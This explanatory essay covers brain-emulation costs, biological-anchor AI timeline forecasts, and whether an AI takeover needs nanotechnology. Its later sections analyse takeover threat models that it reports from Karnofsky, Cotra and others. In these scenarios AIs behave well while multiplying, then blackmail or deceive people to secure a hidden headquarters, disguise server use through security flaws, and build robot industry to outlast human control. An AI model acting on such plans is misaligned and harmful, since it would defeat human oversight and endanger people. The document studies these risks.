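Advanced AI might speed up the work enough to solve this problem. It could probably take over the tracing and design better experiments, but the physical work would still take time. The Wellcome Trust's plan for a mouse brain was to run 20 electron microscopes for five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so the same method would take 240,000 microscope-years. Expansion microscopy might reduce this to about 16,000 if engineers could make the fastest light microscopes sharp enough. Scanning a brain in one year would then require 16,000 microscopes and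 more than a thousand laboratory workers, or robots to replace them. A rich country could afford that, but it would have to build the equipment first.

Plasticity is a harder problem, because scientists don't know the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. A model with fixed connections might respond convincingly for a few minutes, but it could not form a new memory, let alone carry out a research project. To find the rules, experimenters could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, then preserve them and examine their molecules. The neurons must first mature for one to three months, and each experiment destroys the neuron, so it captures only one moment. Nobody knows how many experiments would be enough, but a million might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion.

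Small errors in these rules could matter a great deal. Drugs, lack of sleep and minor genetic differences all change how people learn and feel. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem like the original person at first and then gradually change, as people sometimes do on long-term medication. The team would need to watch it for a long time to detect this, which would be a problem if they needed it for urgent work.

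The steps also have to happen in order. A team would need data on plasticity before it could properly test a mouse emulation, and that emulation would have to work before the team destroyed a volunteer's brain. Chemically treating a human brain takes several weeks by itself. Even with superintelligent help, unlimited money and no mistakes, the process would probably take about six months, and more than a year seems more likely.

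Running the emulation would be expensive. Schons puts the memory for a human-scale model at 1 to 3 petabytes. An Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model would take roughly 12,500 to 37,500 of them. A reasonable range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, depending on how many weak synapses a team could leave out and how much memory plasticity would need. At $2 an hour each, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, while an experienced professional might cost $200 an hour. If a leading AI model needs 8 to 16 chips, those 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of it.

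Newer chips with 288 gigabytes of memory would reduce the number of chips needed for the same model to between about 3,500 and 10,400, and better software might reduce it further. Speed is another limit. Hanson imagined typical emulations thinking about a thousand times faster than people. A detailed model updates its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and thousands of chips have to exchange signals before the next update. At 100 times human speed, they would have one microsecond for each update, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network. Current equipment could perhaps reach five times human speed, so one emulated researcher would do the work of a few people but cost as much as hundreds.

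Those costs might be justified for a few minds if they were uniquely trustworthy. But Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people, so they would not be copies of anyone in particular. Nobody knows how even a perfect copy of a trusted person would behave with no body, many duplicates and perhaps a great deal of power. Researchers who only want to study human values can already question living people.

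The estimate of six months to a year also relies on help from a superintelligence, which the emulated researchers were supposed to make safe. People should not let that AI write the rules by which emulated minds learn unless they can trust it, and if they can trust it to build human minds, they have much less need for emulated researchers. Without its help, Schons's dates apply, and producing those researchers would take decades.

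The case for funding emulation now is therefore strongest if governments stop the development of more powerful AI and use the time to prepare. How much early funding would achieve depends on what the halt allows. Suppose AI systems that can do most of the research already exist, so that emulation takes 12 months, and that the halt has a constant risk of collapse and lasts 12 months on average. The halt then has a 37 per cent chance of lasting until emulation is ready. If $100 million spent today brought emulation ten days closer, the money would make a difference only if the halt collapsed in the last ten days of those 12 months, and the chance of that is about 1 per cent. The gain is so small because the AI systems could quickly redo most of the earlier work.

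If the halt came before such systems existed, money spent today might save years instead of days. But the halt would then have to last until the late 2040s even on Schons's optimistic forecast, and possibly until the end of the century.

Bostrom's worry about neuromorphic AI is a weaker objection to such funding than it was in 2014. Current AI systems already do a great deal that their makers cannot explain, and brain scans contributed little to their development. Suppose, roughly, that neuroscience accounts for 3 per cent of AI progress and that a $100 million grant is 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant research. The grant would then bring AI forward by about 0.2 per cent of a year, or 18 hours. However, a single important discovery about how brains learn could bring AI forward by far more than this estimate suggests, and emulation researchers need to make discoveries of that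 kind.

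## Have AI timelines depended on knowledge of the brain?

Forecasters have looked to neuroscience for designs that engineers could copy and for estimates of how much computation AI needs. Brain research did not supply the designs, and AI advanced without them. The estimates shaped the best-known forecast of the early 2020s, which put advanced AI around 2052, but forecasters in 2026 rely on other evidence.

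### Kurzweil's plan to learn from the brain

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, predicted that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, conversing so well that nobody could tell them from people. He expected supercomputers to be powerful enough to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and personal computers to be that powerful by 2020. To create the software, he expected engineers to learn how each region of the brain processes information and write programs that work in the same way.

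Kurzweil based his dates for the software on brain scanning, whose resolution and capacity he said were doubling every year, a rate that gives about a millionfold increase in 20 years. Scientists had already modeled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected them to understand all the regions in detail within two decades, and good software models of human intelligence to follow by the mid-2020s. One of the scanning methods he discussed used nanobots inside the brain, so his AI forecast drew partly on nanotechnology that had not been built either.

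The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He accepted that the laws of physics allow human-level AI, but thought nobody could usefully estimate how far away it was while much easier questions remained unanswered. He pointed out that mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but even the greatest of them could not have said how far away the proof was. If forced to guess, he would have put human-level AI many centuries or millennia away, although he allowed for surprises.

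In a comment under Aaronson's post, Yudkowsky agreed that people could not use growth in computing power to predict when AI would arrive, but he thought Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that powered flight still looked fifty years away or impossible when it was five years away.

Kurzweil's predicted date has held up much better than his account of how AI would get there. Language models passed short versions of the Turing test in 2025, but neuroscientists still cannot explain in detail how all the brain's regions work. Aaronson was right that the basic questions would stay open, but wrong to assume that somebody had to answer them before AI could get very far.

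### What deep learning took from neuroscience

Engineers did borrow from neuroscience, mostly long before Kurzweil wrote. Each unit in an artificial neural network adds up its inputs and passes on a signal, a simplified version of what a neuron does. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the idea in 1943. Later, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges in one small part of the scene. Their work helped inspire the networks that made computers good at recognising images.

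The methods behind the progress of the 2020s draw much less on knowledge of the brain. Developers train networks by backpropagation, which uses calculus to work out how much each connection contributed to an error, and nobody has shown that brains learn this way. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 as a better way to translate text. Deep learning might never have begun without the early ideas borrowed from the brain, but it did not depend on the discoveries that Kurzweil was waiting for.

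### How much computation does a brain perform?

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted when human-level AI would appear by estimating the brain's computing power. He began with the retina because scientists understood its computations best. He estimated how much computing a machine would need to do the same work, then scaled the answer up to a whole brain and got 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and human-level AI to appear, around 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, as Yudkowsky noted in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), but human-level AI did not follow.

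*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a 1998 paper by Bostrom, gave a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each and 100 signals a second, and allowed for the information in each signal. He argued that superintelligence could arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. He also expected neuroscience to help with designing the software.

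The two estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, but this shifts the timeline by only about 20 years if computing power doubles every 18 months. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how often synapses carry signals. More recent estimates are 0.1 to 2 times a second on average, far below Bostrom's 100. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and one operation per signal, the brain would perform between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

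A larger problem is that these figures are for a brain that already knows how to think. Developers must also train a neural network, which takes far more computation than running it for a second.

### From one childhood to all of evolution

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on training instead. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the computation needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her simplest anchor is the computation a person's brain performs while growing up. She assumed 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years:

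10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

Her highest anchor is the computation of every animal brain since neurons first evolved. Most of those animals were tiny, so Cotra used nematode worms as the average. She assumed 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ operations a second, for 10¹⁶ seconds:

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in 2025, took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Companies seldom publish figures for their newest models, some of which have probably used more. A training run of 10²⁶ operations equals the computation a brain does over 100 human upbringings, but would have to be a million billion times larger to match the computation done over evolution.

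Cotra thought the computation of one upbringing was probably too low an estimate, because AI systems need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. Babies may also inherit a head start from evolution, such as a readiness to recognise faces or learn a language. She therefore set this anchor's middle estimate at about 1,000 times the computation of one upbringing.

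The estimate based on evolution is probably too high, because natural selection does not optimize for using little computation. Cotra's example was AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the computer game *StarCraft II*. Its training took about as much computation as all the world's animal brains performed in a fraction of a second, yet it was far more capable than the first animals with neurons. However, her evolution estimate counts only the computation in brains. The total could be much higher if an AI also needed a simulated world as rich as the one animals evolved in.

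### How Cotra reached a date

Between these extremes, Cotra put the most weight on neural networks that perform about ten times as much computation per second as a brain. The computation needed to train one depends heavily on its "horizon", roughly how much experience is needed to tell whether it did well. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be months for learning to run a long project.

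The amount of computation needed for training depends heavily on the horizon, which is roughly how much experience each training example takes. As a simplification, suppose the network performs 10¹⁶ operations per second of experience and needs one example for each of its 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable connections. Training then takes 3 × 10³⁰ operations if each example lasts a second, and about 10³⁸ if each lasts a year. Cotra's own middle estimates ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸. She used neuroscience to help set the size of the network, but not the horizon, which she called her biggest source of uncertainty.

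She then gave each possibility a probability:

| Anchor | What training would require | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation on the scale of one upbringing, with a large allowance for less efficient learning | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network of roughly brain size, with examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A network of that power with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
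| Medium horizon | A network of roughly brain size, with examples lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | A network of roughly brain size, with examples lasting months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation on the scale of all animal brains in history | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | 10% |

Only the genome anchor would probably require a design breakthrough, because researchers would have to learn how so few genetic instructions produce a brain, or invent something equally compact. Cotra pointed out that building an ordinary neural network requires little knowledge of how the brain works.

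These figures assumed the training methods of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra estimated how fast better methods would reduce the computation needed, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much more developers would spend. In this model, transformative AI becomes possible when a developer can afford a large enough training run. The blogger Scott Alexander reported the results in *Biological Anchors* (2022) as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

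In 2022 Cotra brought her median date for transformative AI forward to about 2040, without changing her estimate of the brain. She had decided that AI would not need to do nearly all scientific work to transform the world, because AI that could automate most AI research would soon lead to better AI. Such a system might also learn from short examples.

### Can biology fix the date?

Yudkowsky had attacked the whole approach in 2021. He argued that the date of AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the available computing power. But he wrote that the amount required at each level of knowledge is almost unknown, and that ignorance of any one of the three factors is enough to ruin the forecast.

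He illustrated this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could calculate the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum.

Yudkowsky also denied that intelligence requires at least as much computation as the brain performs. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to perform many operations at once, whereas a computer chip can perform billions a second one after another. Some tasks that need huge numbers of neurons may therefore need far fewer operations on a chip. He estimated that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy for its computation as physics requires. This is weaker evidence, because a machine can waste energy without performing unnecessary operations. But together, the energy estimate and the difference in speed make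 it unlikely that evolution found the most efficient possible way to think.

Yudkowsky closed by predicting that, two years before the end of the world, somebody would publish another biological estimate putting AGI 30 years away. The prediction appears on the wiki page *Bio Anchors*.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy agreed with many of the criticisms but still found the method useful. He argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) that its purpose was to set limits on when advanced AI might arrive. He reasoned that if a training run using as much computation as evolution would probably produce advanced AI, and developers will be able to afford one by a certain date, then advanced AI will probably arrive by that date, and a cheaper way of building it would only make it arrive sooner.

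This is a good defence against people who thought advanced AI was centuries away, but it doesn't support 2052 as a best guess. If the limits are loose and better methods keep appearing, the most likely date could be much earlier, as Yudkowsky expected.

### Why 2052 now looks too late

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) traced most of Cotra's error to her estimate of progress in training methods. She had based it mainly on a study of how quickly researchers reduced the computation needed to train an image-recognition program to the level of one from 2012. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model. Progress on the hardest current tasks has been much faster, because researchers had more left to discover.

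Later estimates suggest that better methods make training about three times as efficient each year, whereas Cotra had assumed an annual improvement of about 30 per cent. Including higher spending and cheaper computing, her figures implied that the effective size of the largest training runs would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold.

Training runs would take about 22 years to grow by a factor of 10¹² at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster one. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a new version of the model in which AI could speed up AI research, and its median year was 2043. When John Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the median moved to 2030.

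Errors about the brain would matter much less. Cotra calculated that a brain-like network that used ten times as much computation would take about 100 times as much to train, because it would also need more examples. Developers would make up that factor of 100 in about three and a half years if training computation grew 3.6-fold a year, or about two years if it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander also reports that the result barely changes if the model uses only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

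Recent growth rates also give a rough check on the anchors. If training became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 2025 was equivalent to about 2.4 × 10²⁸ operations at 2020 efficiency. That is more than Cotra's middle estimate of 10²⁷ for the lifetime anchor, but about 400 times less than her short-horizon estimate of 10³¹. So she was probably right to give the lifetime anchor little weight, and the short-horizon estimate could still prove correct within a few years.

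Yudkowsky expected AI before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because somebody would find a better approach. Alexander thinks deep learning is succeeding quickly. Others count the "reasoning" models of 2024, which do more computation before they answer, as the kind of new approach Yudkowsky had in mind. On either view, he was right that the 2050s were too late. But his claim that we can learn almost nothing from biological estimates was too strong, since correcting the growth rates in the same model gives a plausible date.

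### What forecasters use now

Most current forecasts extrapolate from what AI systems can already do. METR, which evaluates AI, times skilled people on various tasks and estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below a chosen level. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that this length will double every 170 days. At that rate, the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time would grow from 26 minutes to a working month in about four years.

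Nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace human researchers, so the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, also looks at other evidence. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

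In a later update, AI Futures Project gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that they already worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would therefore have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who liked AI were less willing to take part. Starting from a 1.2-fold speed-up would add about a year to the 21 months.

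Forecasts based on company revenue and on task lengths gave similar dates. This is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three forecasts and acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

To take over research, AI must also have "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. One of the project's forecasters took this as a reason to expect an automated coder sooner. Checkable tasks can't represent all of AI research, but these results are much more direct evidence about automating it than a count of the brain's synapses is.

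### How far apart are the current forecasts?

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In November he changed his mind and predicted, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His reasons included progress in fields where a computer can check the answers, and METR's finding, after three months inside Anthropic, that AI was speeding up the company's research.

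The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year if nobody slows development, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious than Kokotajlo. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they debated whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, found that many people had shortened their timelines after METR's report but that many sceptics remained.

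### Would these forecasts change without neuroscience?

The AI Futures Project's and Patel's timelines would hardly change without knowledge of the brain. The AI Futures Project's main inputs are task lengths, revenue and the speed of programmers, and Patel's reasons concern what AI has achieved in mathematics and AI research. These forecasters still compare how well and how fast AI and people do a job, but that requires no theory of the brain. The existence of human beings also shows that general intelligence is physically possible, and people knew that long before they knew about synapses.

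Neuroscience mattered more to the earlier forecasts. Kurzweil's route to AI depended on it, though a date in the 2020s turned out not to. To calculate her date of 2052, Cotra needed some estimate of the computation AI would require, and she took it from biology. But the date proved too late mainly because she underestimated progress in machine learning.

A slowdown could make neuroscience important again. Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models lack some basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. People can learn a job from far less experience than a language model needs. If developers cannot close that gap with more computing or better training, they may have to find out how brains do it.

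## Does the case for AI takeover hold without nanotechnology?

AI could still take over without nanotechnology, but it would probably need years instead of days, and it would depend on people for much of that time. Killing everyone would be harder than taking control, because people run the power stations, mines and chip factories that keep AI working. To outlive humanity, an AI would first need machines that could do those jobs, and nobody has built them yet.

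### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* is the best-known attempt to argue that AI could take over without exotic technology. Karnofsky set aside why AI systems would turn on people and asked who would win if they did. He assumed each system was only about as capable as a skilled person working remotely from a computer. He thought they could still win because there could be so many of them.

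Karnofsky adapted his figures from Cotra's report on biological anchors, assuming 10³⁰ operations to train the first human-level AI and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run it:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years

The computation used to train one AI could run about 300 million copies of it for a year, equal to around 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also find cheaper ways to run themselves and earn money to rent more computers, which might take their number into the billions.

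The largest AI training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach 10³⁰ operations around 2030. *Counting AGIs*, which allows for electricity shortages, projects a run of that size in about 2034. Both dates are earlier than 2036, the year Karnofsky had in mind.

A company with a human-level AI could also run it on chips other than those used to train it. One reader of *Counting AGIs* argued that such a company would outbid everyone else for computing power, because it could turn that power directly into paid work. On this view, the relevant figure is the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's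 *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, that was 10 to 15 per cent of the world's total.

For each of these amounts, the table uses Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run the AI. For the chips, it uses Epoch AI's estimate of their speed in practice, which is well below their theoretical maximum.

| Source of computation | Copies it could run |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumed training run | 317 million for a year |
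| Largest known training run | 160,000 for a year |
| OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | 4 million at once |
| All the world's AI chips, end of 2025 | 28–42 million at once |

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the world's chips could run 300 million copies by about mid-2028.

The computation needed to run each AI worker is the least certain input, because it rests on estimates of how much computation the brain does. A figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second is equally defensible and would cut every number in the table by a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* avoids brain estimates by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. It compares the number of tokens OpenAI's models processed in a day in 2025 with the number a person would process in a day, or the number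 a model would need to do a person's day of work. It estimates about 7 million workers, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million. Scaling the central estimate up to all the world's AI chips would give roughly 170 to 250 million.

The world's chips could therefore plausibly support Karnofsky's total within a few years, with or without a theory of the brain. But Epoch AI's figure covers only tasks that AI could already do, and the first human-level AI might be inefficient. If it needed 100 times as many tokens as expected to do a job, the same chips would support a hundredth as many workers.

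### From copies to control

A large population of AI programs would still need power over the physical world. Karnofsky expects people to give them much of it by putting them in charge of company decisions, vehicles, robots and perhaps weapons. In his scenario, the AIs mostly behave well while their numbers grow, just as people planning a revolt might avoid attacking their government when they have no chance of winning.

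The AIs' main difficulty would be that people could switch off their servers. Karnofsky thinks the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", a site where they could safely run computers and build equipment. They might pay, deceive or blackmail people into renting property for them, or exploit security flaws to make a company's server farm appear to be doing its normal work. From there they could earn money, recruit more people and make weapons, until governments hesitated to attack them, as governments now hesitate to attack many small countries.

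He doesn't think people would be safe if they ran only a few AIs. The world would then be full of computers that an escaped AI could take over or rent, with few rivals competing for them.

These steps require no new physics, and criminals already do several of them. The weak point is the assumption that AIs made by different companies would all side against people. Karnofsky says that a balance of power between companies or governments wouldn't help if their AIs cooperated against people. That is true, but it doesn't show that they would cooperate. The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so one company's rogue AI would start with a minority of it. If most other AIs stayed loyal to people, they could help find and stop it.

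### Many routes with a shared requirement

People who expect an AI takeover often answer objections to nanotechnology by saying that an AI would have many other ways to take over, so refuting one proves little. Suppose there are five independent ways, each with a 20 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. With only four, the chance is still 59 per cent.

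This reasoning fails if the routes share a requirement. Suppose all five require the AI to secure its own electricity, chips and repairs, and that it has a 30 per cent chance of doing so. The chance of a takeover is then 0.3 × 0.67, or 20 per cent. Refuting one route reduces that only to 18 per cent, but showing that the AI could never secure these would reduce it to zero.

An AI that gained power by any of Karnofsky's routes (blackmail, financial trading, hacking or armed drones) would still run on hardware that wears out. Without nanotechnology or capable robots, it would have to get people to maintain that hardware. It might be able to take over while depending on them. Dictators rely on other people to grow their food and repair their power lines, and an AI that controlled governments and wages could likewise rely on people for maintenance.

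### Why killing everyone is harder

Before killing the people who keep it running, an AI would have to replace them. Ajeya Cotra guesses that keeping today's AIs running takes tens of millions of people. Her *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) proposes watching for the point at which a population of AIs could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Such AIs would need robots or other machines to mine raw materials, make chips, run power stations and repair everything, including the robots. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee) discusses how far away that point is.

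But an AI that didn't care about its own survival could kill everyone without having any replacement for them, and one that did care might wrongly believe it could survive without them.

The AI might not need a complete economy at first, either. Solar panels can work for about 30 years and the world contains many chips, so a few robots could scavenge both while the AI slowly rebuilt industry. But power grids would probably fail soon after people stopped running them, so the AI would need its own electricity supply in advance. Its robots would also have to keep repairing one another with whatever parts they could find. A patient AI would therefore have good reason to wait until it had working factories.

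### Would robots be enough?

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI takeover in a world where neither nanotechnology nor superintelligence is possible. An AI first takes power in one country, ruling through human puppets. It then builds robots that build more robots, partly underground, until they can run an economy without people. Finally, it attacks the rest of the world with biological, nuclear and robotic weapons.

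This scenario shows that nanotechnology is only an illustration in the argument for extinction, since robots could do the same job. But robots that can run an economy haven't been built either. They are more believable than nanotechnology because existing robots already do part of the work and companies are spending money to extend it.

Industrial robots are the most mature part. They weld, lift and assemble reliably, but each usually stays in one place and does one kind of task. The journalist Timothy B. Lee points out to Cotra that a cheap specialised robot can often do 90 per cent of a job if a person brings it the parts. This makes robots and people more productive together, so a factory owner has little reason to pay for a machine that could replace the person completely.

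Humanoid robots could do the remaining work in places designed for people. Companies make thousands or tens of thousands of them a year, but Cotra and Lee agree that they aren't very useful yet. Lee thinks their bodies are a large part of the problem. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just the right force, and human bodies heal and can work for decades. A robot that needs repairs every few days can't replace a worker, even if it moves well. Cotra thinks poor software is the larger obstacle, in which case better AI could make existing robots much more useful.

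Automated laboratories can measure out liquids and run the same test on thousands of samples, and an AI can choose the next test from the results. People still stock most of these laboratories, repair the equipment and handle unusual procedures. An AI could use such a laboratory to develop new materials or organisms, but not to maintain a power grid.

Engineered organisms already copy themselves, which no robot can do. Companies have used modified bacteria to make human insulin since the 1980s. But people feed the bacteria and keep their tanks clean, and no organism makes computer chips or repairs machinery. Cotra thinks a superintelligence might develop small, partly biological machines before anyone had enough humanoid robots. That would bring back the uncertainty about how many experiments nanotechnology would need.

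Even perfect robots would need to know how to do the work. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who know how to set up a particular machine. Cotra replies that chips are scarce and valuable, so companies will have a strong reason to train AI to do those jobs. She also expects later AIs to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly by trial and error.

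Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. As evidence, he cites Starship's delivery robots, which worked well on pavements six years ago but still aren't everywhere. The example is good evidence of how slowly companies deploy machines at present, but weaker evidence of how quickly they would do so if millions of AIs were working on making the machines cheaper.

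### How fast could robots multiply?

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates how quickly robots could build more robots once AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies. American manufacturers produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year, which suggests that factories could reproduce themselves in about two years. Running them day and night under better management might shorten this to about one year. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* used records of what each American industry buys from the others and also found that a fully automated economy would double its output roughly every year.

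The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates assume complete automation, which Lee doubts. They also show why robots would take much longer than Yudkowsky's nanomachines. At one doubling a year, growing from 10,000 capable humanoid robots to 100 million would take a little over 13 years.

Growth could speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the rate doubled after every three doublings, starting from one doubling a year, the same growth would take a little under six years. By then, the number of robots would be doubling about every three weeks. Forethought thinks doubling times of days or weeks might eventually be possible, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

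In the scenario where an AI takes over one country, the AI has about a year to build its robots. That is far too short if it starts with today's robots, because the scenario also requires them to reach a scale comparable to the whole world economy. The scenario would be more plausible if people had already automated most of the work for their own reasons.

### What changes without fast nanotechnology

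The most obvious difference is that a takeover without nanotechnology would be slower. Yudkowsky's one-week route would give people almost no warning, but an AI relying on robots would need years of mining, construction and power generation, which satellite operators and electricity companies would notice.

However, people might not realise that what they were seeing was a warning. New robot factories would look like economic growth, and governments would probably welcome them for the wealth and military strength they brought. People would have ample evidence that AI was becoming able to operate without them, but much less about whether it intended to.

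Without nanotechnology, an AI would also need human help for longer. While it needed tens of millions of workers, they could stop it by refusing to work en masse, although it might deceive them or reward them for obeying. Forethought expects that people will follow detailed instructions from AI before robots can replace them, perhaps wearing cameras so that it can watch and advise them. It estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Most of those workers would be unable to tell what the whole project was for. Cotra points out that once an AI needed only thousands or hundreds of workers, volunteers or coerced people would be enough. People would therefore gradually lose the power to stop an AI by refusing to work, well before it could do without them entirely.

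A plan that takes years can also fail at more points. Somebody might trace a payment, inspect a factory or find a hidden program on a server, and each discovery would give people a chance to improve their defences. But the AI would have more time to correct its mistakes, including mistakes about how people detect it.

An attack without nanotechnology would also be more likely to leave survivors. Unlike Yudkowsky's nanomachines, diseases, nuclear weapons and drones would reach people unevenly, and some people would live in remote places or have time to take shelter. A RAND Corporation scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that exterminating humanity would be harder than many people assume. That difficulty is a good reason to think extinction less likely than disempowerment. It is less reassuring about disempowerment, because a few scattered survivors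 could not easily take the world back from an AI with its own factories.

### Could people correct their mistakes in time?

If AI becomes dangerous gradually, people may be able to make it safe the way they made cars and aeroplanes safer, by using each version and fixing what goes wrong. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this argument against Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that engineers will get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity can survive mistakes only until an AI is able to defeat it, so every safety measure has to work by then.

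Barnett and his colleagues reply that nothing passes instantly from helpless to all-powerful. Nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, they say, but it couldn't conquer the world either. They expect AIs to spend time in this middle range, resisting control in some situations and failing to in others, while people learn from the failures. They also point out that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, because OpenAI released them, saw problems and fixed them.

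This argument is considerably stronger without fast nanotechnology. If an AI could go from a rented server to its own global industry in a week, the middle range might be too short to use, but engineers could replace their models many times if the change took ten years.

But even if AI develops slowly, people can still lose control of it suddenly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to dragons that people try to enslave while they are young. However slowly the dragons grow, once mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so they can't teach us how slow growth affects safety. That is fair, but Karnofsky makes the same point with real events, civil wars and revolutions. People can go from obeying a government to fighting it very quickly once they see that enough others will join them.

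The disagreement depends on whether failures in weak AIs show what strong ones would do. Engineers can fix an AI that lies or cheats when they catch it. They learn much less from an AI that behaves well because it expects to lose a fight, and they can't safely test it by giving it a real chance to win. Microsoft is a poor comparison because its employees can refuse orders or talk to the police, while copies of one AI might not disagree with each other in this way.

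AIs would still find it difficult to keep a plan secret for years. Suppose that people have a 20 per cent chance each year of finding clear proof of the plan. Their chance would be about 0.4 per cent over a week, but 89 per cent over ten years. They would then have to act on the proof, which might mean switching off systems that their hospitals, companies and armies depended on. If the AIs had no plan, and each turned on people only when it saw that it could win, there might be no proof to find beforehand.

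Intervening would require greater sacrifices as automation spread. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a late stage at which removing all humans from the production of AI would increase output. She expects that by then every country would rely on a fully automated military and AI systems could easily take over if they tried. People would have watched each step towards that point and might have approved most of them.

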